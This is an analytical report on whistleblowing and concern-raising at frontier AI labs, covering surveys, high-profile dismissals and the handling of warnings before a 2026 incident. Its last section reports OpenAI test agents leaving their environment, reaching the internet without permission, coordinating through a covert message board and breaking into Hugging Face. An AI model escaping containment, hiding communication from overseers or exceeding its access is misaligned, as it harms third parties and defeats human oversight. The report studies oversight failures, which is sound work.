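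A survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta is under way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed it with Coventry University. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results yet.

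Frontier lab staff are hard to survey because stronger anonymity would make frightened employees more willing to answer but would also make it harder to verify who they are. Respondents to AIWI's survey need not name their employer, and every question is optional. AIWI therefore has to check by other means that they work at a frontier lab, for example with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and a wary engineer could well notice the inconsistency.

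Companies can also make such research harder. AIWI told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels. Restrictions on public speech are another obstacle. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they may say publicly. Employees under such limits may hesitate to answer a researcher's questions even if they are free to argue with their managers.

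### The 82 percent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In the poll, 82 percent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

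The 82 percent figure covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a person who sat through an exaggerated sales pitch without correcting it would count. The question also covered any such meeting, however long ago, so an engineer who stayed quiet once counts the same as one who never objects. The figure is close to the 85 percent that Morrison and Milliken found among working MBA students, which gives little reason to think people at AI companies are unusually likely to stay silent.

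The wording also made fear part of the question, so someone who kept quiet because they expected nobody to act had no obvious reason to say yes. The poll therefore can't show whether fear matters more than futility. The slightly higher figure for blacklisting than for equity also matters little, because even a random sample of 500 people would leave each figure uncertain by about four percentage points.

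Readers would need to know how many people answered, where the agency found them and how it checked where they worked before treating these numbers as rates for OpenAI or Anthropic. "AI worker" could describe someone who trains frontier models or someone who installs chatbots for retailers. A marketing agency also benefits from a result that journalists want to repeat. The poll is best taken as a sign that some people who work with AI worry about their reputation and their shares, which fits what engineers told Widder and colleagues about money and bad references.

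### What a collective letter shows

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. That is more open dissent than one might expect if fear were as widespread as the poll suggests. If most of the signers worked at the leading companies, and Jasmine Wang's guess about the size of the industry is roughly right, they made up 6 to 8 percent of the staff there.

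A substantial minority will put their names to a view that could slow their employers down, but signing a letter is much easier than stopping a release. The signatories shared the risk, and a company could not easily dismiss hundreds of its staff over a petition. The engineer who notices an odd log line may be the only person who has seen it, and if she reported it, her manager would know who had complained. The letter was also about policy for the whole industry, so nobody had to say that a particular colleague had made a mistake. At a company whose leaders share the letter's aim, signing it may not be dissent.

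The other 92 to 94 percent are harder to interpret. Presumably some disagreed with the letter or never saw it, while others agreed but were afraid to sign. Any signatures kept from the public would complicate the count further, since they show that a person agreed, but not that the person was willing to let an employer know.

Bargaining power probably matters as well. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarised an Axios report about elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Competition for talent had brought some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and they could also get favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to speak in public. This fits Near and Miceli's idea that managers have less freedom to punish people they can't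 easily replace. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests that even sought-after researchers can't count on this protection.

The letter and the poll are therefore compatible. An engineer could sign *Pacing the Frontier* in July and say nothing the following week in a meeting about her own team's launch, with her manager in the room. The number of signatures doesn't show how many concerns people raised that month or how many led to a change.

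### Fear, futility and not knowing whom to tell

How often each reason for silence appears depends partly on how researchers ask about it. The Movchan poll asked about professional risk and found a lot of it. The academic interviewers asked more openly about obstacles and heard more about deadlines, missing authority and decisions that had already been made. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 percent said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Those auditors had spoken up as part of their job, and protection from retaliation would not have made anyone act on their advice.

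Not knowing where to take a concern gets less attention, although it may be common. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers decide whether there is time for an ethics review. An interviewee in Rakova and colleagues' study kept encountering the question "Whose job is this?" when raising algorithmic fairness, because the subject was so new that nobody was clearly responsible for it.

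Ignorance of how to report can result from the other two problems, so telling people where to go may not be enough to solve it. One insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Asking suggests that the person has something to report. An engineer who expects nobody to act on a report also has little reason to learn the procedure.

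To separate the reasons people stay silent, a survey could ask staff whether they had noticed a safety problem in the past year, whether they told anyone, whom they told and what happened next. Those who told no one could choose more than one reason. The survey would also show how many staff had noticed a problem, which testimonies and petitions do not, so researchers could compare the concerns staff raised with the ones they kept to themselves.

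## What happened to AI staff who raised concerns

The public record for a few AI workers runs from the first message in which they raised a concern to what happened to them afterward. Most of these cases come from OpenAI and Google. Most ended with the person out of a job, and the employer usually denies that the concern was the reason.

### A blocked paper at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics research team. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The risks it covered included the models' energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Her manager approved the paper before executives blocked its publication, according to AIWI's collection of whistleblowing cases from public sources.

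Gebru asked Google who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a leaving date if it refused to tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked relevant work and that its authors had submitted it too late for a proper review.

Some 7,000 people signed a letter of protest, and members of Congress opened a formal inquiry. The paper still came out in 2021. Google reorganised its work on AI ethics, which AIWI counts as an effect of Gebru's case. But Google may have done this to repair its reputation, and nothing suggests that the executives came to agree with Gebru about the paper.

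### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and declined to sign. This put about $2 million at risk, which AIWI says was 85 percent of his family's net worth. He thought the company was close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and was not ready for it. He also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

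Kokotajlo first described his refusal on LessWrong, an internet forum, and the news site Vox then published the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox soon published company documents, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity and told former staff that it released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

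Altman may well be right that OpenAI never used the clause, but someone who stands to lose $2 million has good reason to keep quiet even if it has never happened to anyone else. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The count of five is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI released, since most would have no reason to announce it.

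In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the company required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower payments from the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The same summer, Senator Schatz's office wrote to OpenAI, asking it to describe its non-retaliation policies and its reporting channels, including who the channels report to.

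### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo also helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticising them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

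All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. OpenAI replied that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

The letter and the interviews around it contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo in the main newspaper report, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer thought the signatories' agreements with OpenAI might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, because people released from a non-disparagement agreement still have the ordinary duty to keep a company's secrets. It is also hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether the signatories were barred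 from saying more or had nothing more to say.

AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing a proposed federal act and California's SB 53, the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers. In the same text, AIWI also says the direct link to policy is unknown, which is the safer claim. OpenAI's retreat over vested equity is easier to trace to Kokotajlo and Vox because it came within days of the reports.

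### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which was responsible for keeping control of AI more capable than people. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that the information the two had allegedly leaked was not publicly known.

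thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave in a podcast. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty.

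He said the leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shown to three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

Both versions could be partly true. He may have shared something the rules forbade, and managers he had embarrassed in front of the board may have been less willing to forgive it. Nobody outside the company can compare his treatment with that of a colleague who shared a similar document but had never written to the board.

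### Departures in 2026

KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* described two very different departures in February 2026. In one, OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false". Her opposition and the complaint against her could both be real, but outsiders have little except the order of events to judge by, because a company has good reasons to keep the evidence in a discrimination case private.

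The other person to leave, researcher Zoë Hitzig, resigned after two years over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in a *New York Times* essay that the advertisements could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI had begun testing them that week, so her objection came too late to stop the test, though it may have influenced later decisions.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same month, saying he would turn to poetry. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he described no particular incident. The warning was too general for the public or Anthropic's board to investigate, though it may still have mattered to colleagues who knew what he had worked on.

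Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September reached a much larger audience. Coxon trained new models, and had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he found Anthropic's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested.

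*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Senior colleagues don't usually endorse departing critics, but Hubinger didn't say what anyone would do about the concern. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of slowing development. Coxon's warning probably contributed, but it is uncertain how much, because it came shortly after a report on how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

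### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and had publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Much of it concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can read this text and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this readable reasoning. By summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs in which models would do more of their reasoning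 without writing it down.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. In August he and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

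Korbak was meanwhile the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He had argued internally that METR would get too little access, but the vice-president for safety research wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

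On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers and others. They named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

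Each of them reports hearing a different reason. The table combines that report with posts and statements in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and Financial Express.

| Researcher | Work on safety | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's inquiry | Used "unsanctioned channels" to communicate with a third party | Dealing with METR was his job |
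| Balesni | Sought an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Promoted the idea of "pacing" AI development | Accessed an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting work, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

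The three researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing which information they had mishandled. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He later said that part of him hoped it had only been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

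OpenAI says that an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It told the US public radio network NPR that the three researchers had broken rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem. In a public statement, its research leaders said there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and that they would keep the details private, as they generally do in employment matters.

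If that is right, the researchers may have been rebutting the wrong accusations. They can't answer an accusation that OpenAI has not made public, and outsiders can't judge it.

The researchers sent their letter to the board and the company's safety committees. It recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers go on talking to the wider safety field. Company leaders said they strongly agreed with all three recommendations, which was easy to do because they largely restated commitments the company had already made.

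On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter set a deadline of 13 November. The letter also cited earlier internal warnings about testing. By early December, the press had reported no reply from OpenAI and no lawsuit or ruling over the dismissals.

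OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking them to commitments under a White House accord it had signed two days before the dismissals. The agreements therefore can't count as a result of the researchers' letter, though they show that OpenAI didn't use the dismissals as a reason to give up on assessors. All three researchers object to the terms, which thezvi describes as far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. For example, the assessors can't read internal Slack messages.

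### Retaliation or discipline

A leak inquiry will tend to reach outspoken safety researchers even if nobody wants to punish them, because the staff most likely to criticise the company are also the most likely to talk to outside groups such as METR or Redwood. An investigator who looks only for unapproved contact with such groups will therefore find mostly critics, and so will a manager who wants a reason to get rid of critics.

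The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. If someone objects to a company decision every few weeks, any dismissal will come soon after an objection. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026), stresses that OpenAI pledged to work with outside evaluators and then fired people for allegedly sharing information with them. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can sincerely want outside evaluators on terms it controls and still punish staff who deal with them on other terms. Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral.

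Comparing how OpenAI treated quieter colleagues would be more revealing, but only OpenAI has those records. It questioned others in the same inquiry, and some of them may also have used disappearing messages, which Korbak says are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If they did, and kept their jobs with a reminder about the rules, the case for retaliation would be much stronger. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it dismissed everyone who had done the same things, including people who had never criticised it.

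The company also has reasons to stay silent regardless of who is right. Explaining a dismissal can invite a lawsuit, expose other employees or reveal the secret at issue. thezvi adds that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for, and that the company looked worse once he made this public. An employer that learned from this would say less next time, even with a good case.

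A third possibility is that the employee did break a rule but the punishment was still selective. Managers often overlook small breaches, and may stop doing so for someone who has become a nuisance. Proof of the breach would not show whether this happened. The company's messages and its records of similar cases might help, and a court could order the company to hand them over if the law gave the employee a claim. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who thinks that Californian law does not cover disclosures to private safety groups. Bullock withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were acceptable.

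### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

An OpenAI engineer who watches three colleagues leave in one afternoon has to guess what would get her fired. The company may have punished them for speaking out, or for mishandling information, in which case she can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake because she doesn't know what they did. In either case, being cautious mostly means sending fewer messages to outsiders and raising fewer objections that might draw attention to those messages.

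Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from a party to the dispute, but it is credible because the people best placed to confirm it would take a risk by doing so. thezvi noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or an ordinary instruction not to discuss a personnel matter.

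In their letter, the three blamed both the decision to dismiss them and the way OpenAI carried out and announced the dismissals. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. OpenAI's leaders replied that they remained extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An anxious employee can't test that promise without risking their job. thezvi argues that OpenAI would need signals that involve some sacrifice on its part, such as visibly letting staff criticise the company and work with outside auditors without damage to their careers. Korbak's old post about being allowed to complain was once such a signal, but his dismissal has probably destroyed most of its value, even if the two were unrelated.

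### Unclear rules about assessors

Ryan Greenblatt's position shows how hard it was to tell which communications were allowed. Within a few months he was an outside advocate for a policy that some OpenAI staff supported, a contractor for the organisation that OpenAI had let in to investigate, and the suspected source of a leak. A message to him about the Hugging Face logs could count as cooperation with an approved inquiry, while one about model designs sent the same day could count as a breach. Balesni had permission to discuss one proposal with him, and Korbak had an assignment that involved him. Both may have thought this allowed more than it did.

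OpenAI says that its policies were clear. In an open letter, the fired researchers wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its procedures as it went along. They said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A team's habits can differ from written policy for months before an investigation draws attention to the difference. The letter urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

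Anthropic took a more explicit approach in October. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with them, except in listed categories such as model architectures, which it considered likely to leak. An engineer can follow that rule without knowing what her managers think of METR. But she may still be unsure how to separate an architecture from a safety problem it causes, which was close to the central issue in the dispute at OpenAI.

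OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research also reduce the guesswork, but they require the assessor to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who lacks prior approval. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Neither option helps an employee who wants to find out, before her manager hears of it, whether her concern makes sense to an expert. Wang said she feared that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on.

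### Patterns, and the cases nobody hears about

AIWI's collection covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures at AI and large technology companies. Besides Gebru and Kokotajlo, the named whistleblowers are Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents; Jack Poulson, who left Google over a censored search engine for China; Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla; and Shane Jones, who warned about violent and sexual pictures from a Microsoft image generator.

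All six tried internal channels before going outside. Poulson spent about a month seeking answers within Google before he resigned. In the older cases that Beri and Baker studied, however, half of the first reports went to an outsider. Still, these six cases count against the idea that technology staff typically go to the press at the first disagreement.

Three of the six staff who raised concerns later founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company he complained about. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but can't find work.

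AIWI also found that some change at the company followed in all 22 named cases. However, it chose these cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies for their side. A whistleblower whose disclosure changed nothing is less likely to become well known, so this success rate is probably a poor guide to what the next whistleblower can expect.

The 16 anonymous disclosures all reached the public through journalists, between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Six of the 16 concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, which could reflect worse conditions at those companies, more reporters with sources there, or both. Anonymity has limits. According to another disclosure, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked articles with internal messages and documents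 to work out which employees had access to the information.

Every case here became public because something went wrong between an employee and a company, or because the employee gave up on the company. Suppose staff at one company raise 200 safety concerns in a year. Managers settle 190 of them properly, and three of the other ten end in a public dispute. Newspapers would report three bad outcomes and no good ones. They would report the same three if managers had settled only 20 properly and staff had given up on the other 177. Public cases can show that a company sometimes treats a concern badly, but not how often it does so.

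The public record leaves out concerns that failed quietly as well as those that were quietly resolved. Some employees accept a settlement, move to another team or leave without explanation. Some of the more than 500 people who reportedly left OpenAI under its old agreements may have raised concerns that nobody acted on, and for years they had a financial reason not to mention them.

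## How warnings were handled before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some earlier concerns that had not prevented the incident then became public. OpenAI published part of what its staff had noticed in the weeks before the incident, and journalists found employee warnings that the company had not disclosed.

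### From late May to 20 July

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents working on separate tasks left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI published these facts in a technical report on 26 August, without explaining what the team did next.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders linked it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and saw that agents in the test were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

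Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out the internal system that held the message board. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the system. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and, on 6 July, reported a flaw in the software to the outside company that makes it. The leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

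Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests only after another internal alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

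Outsiders have had little chance to check the earlier part of this timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt spent at OpenAI, and mostly covers 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of that week only. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected in a September letter that the company had dictated the terms. By 7 July, staff had let one test continue and restarted the others, so the public account of who knew what in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

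### Silence, misjudgement or a lost message

WIRED concluded that staff who knew about the message board apparently did not report it to the right leaders. WIRED could not find out why; when it asked, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

At least three explanations fit what OpenAI has published about the team in May. Its members may have been worried and kept it to themselves. They may not have been worried, since models often cheat on tests and a researcher might see one more case as a bug to fix. Or they may have told someone, perhaps their manager or the people running the training, who did not pass it on. Better protection from retaliation would help only if the team was afraid. If its members misjudged what they saw, they needed a clear rule about what counts as an emergency. If they raised a concern that was not passed on, they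 needed a route from the research teams to the security leaders.

OpenAI attributes the way the warnings were handled to misjudgement and poor coordination. The company wrote that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its existing safety and security categories, and that recognising them can take several specialist teams. This explanation is plausible, but it is also more comfortable for a company than staff being afraid to speak up, and OpenAI has not published the team's account.

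Nobody kept quiet about the problem on 27 June. A tool triggered an alert, people investigated it, and the on-call staff made a decision. They misjudged how serious the problem was, or possibly what they were entitled to stop. They had also learned about the message board, but nine days later the leaders still had not heard about it.

Responders communicated the software flaw much more effectively, reporting it to the manufacturer the day after they investigated the outage. Security staff everywhere have a standard procedure for reporting a flaw in someone else's product and know who should receive the report. OpenAI had no equally familiar procedure for reporting agents that had started writing to each other.

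Responders fixed only what the intruder had used. The rebuilt system happened not to include the old messages, so one of the strangest signs was no longer visible when testing resumed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that his team had not known of the agents' covert communication at that point and had been working from a "wildly different" theory of what had happened. Yet the responders of 27 June had seen the message board. Either they did not pass this on, or the people handling the outage did not connect it with the outage.

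Between 8 and 19 July, the process failed at the first step, which is noticing a problem. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run them on these tests.

### The emailed warnings

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, saying OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

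The newspaper, which saw the messages, described the two employees as ignored. "Overruled" may be more accurate, because their warning reached people with the power to act, who answered it but did not act on it. That answer gave the employees good reason to expect little from a second email.

Two OpenAI employees told the Times that workers had also spent months raising concerns about model testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

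Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, answered that the company takes all security reports and concerns seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He also acknowledged a need to move faster on security. His reply, as reported by the Times, does not address the emails, and having internal channels matters little when employees have already written directly to the executives.

Frenkel and colleagues also describe how OpenAI treated outside researchers who found security flaws. When a company called Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote to its researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation submitted a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme. The report made little progress until he contacted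 Stuckey and friends at the company, who then responded well. These researchers had no jobs at OpenAI to lose, so their experience is weak evidence about fear among staff, but it suggests that the handling of a report could depend on personal contacts even when a formal channel existed.

### Allowing for hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. This hindsight bias is a particular risk here because people now see the alert of 27 June as the start of a break-in. The on-call staff saw suspicious activity during a test that asked models to attack software, so they expected some of it.

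OpenAI's executives may also have received dozens of emails that spring about dangers that never materialised, and no newspaper would have reported those emails. The two employees were right about monitoring, but that doesn't show that an executive could have picked out their email from the others.

A fairer question is whether stopping made sense given what people knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing a test for a day costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above one in 500. The on-call staff could therefore justify a pause without foreseeing the Hugging Face break-in, as long as they could not rule out something like it.

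At that threshold, though, as many as 499 of every 500 pauses would be unnecessary. Colleagues would complain about each one, and nobody would know which pause had prevented a disaster. A responder whose performance reviews depend on keeping research moving therefore has a reason to let tests continue, even if the company would benefit from more caution.

Some of the other decisions are harder to excuse on the grounds that the problems were clear only in hindsight. In May, agents were using the internet without permission, which could be recognised as a breach at the time. By 5 July responders had found a serious compromise of an internal system, and testing resumed two days later even though the leaders did not know what agents had been doing there. The executives' reply to the emails is open to criticism regardless of what happened afterwards. According to the Times, they cited the schedule,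 when they could have argued that the existing monitoring was adequate. Schedules also put pressure on safety decisions before NASA's two space shuttle disasters.

OpenAI said in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, it said they "should have", which concedes a fault. It also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

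It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so any version it could have used in the spring would probably have been weaker. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff had an alert and let the test continue.

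Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the July incident. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. The wiki incident was another missed warning only if someone at OpenAI knew about it before July.

### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* in The Indian Express.

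Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*) and that the failures become more dangerous as models become more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, and did not blame them (extract in Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

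OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also had a recent example of trial and error working. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, noticed new kinds of failure, paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff were using that model in their own work, which may be why its failures got attention sooner than those of agents running unwatched in a test.

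A company can learn from small failures only if people recognise them and someone acts. OpenAI had several small failures between May and early July and learned too little from them to prevent a large one. Robinson proposes running AI companies more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. By that standard, the outcome should never have depended on whether the on-call staff judged a single alert correctly.

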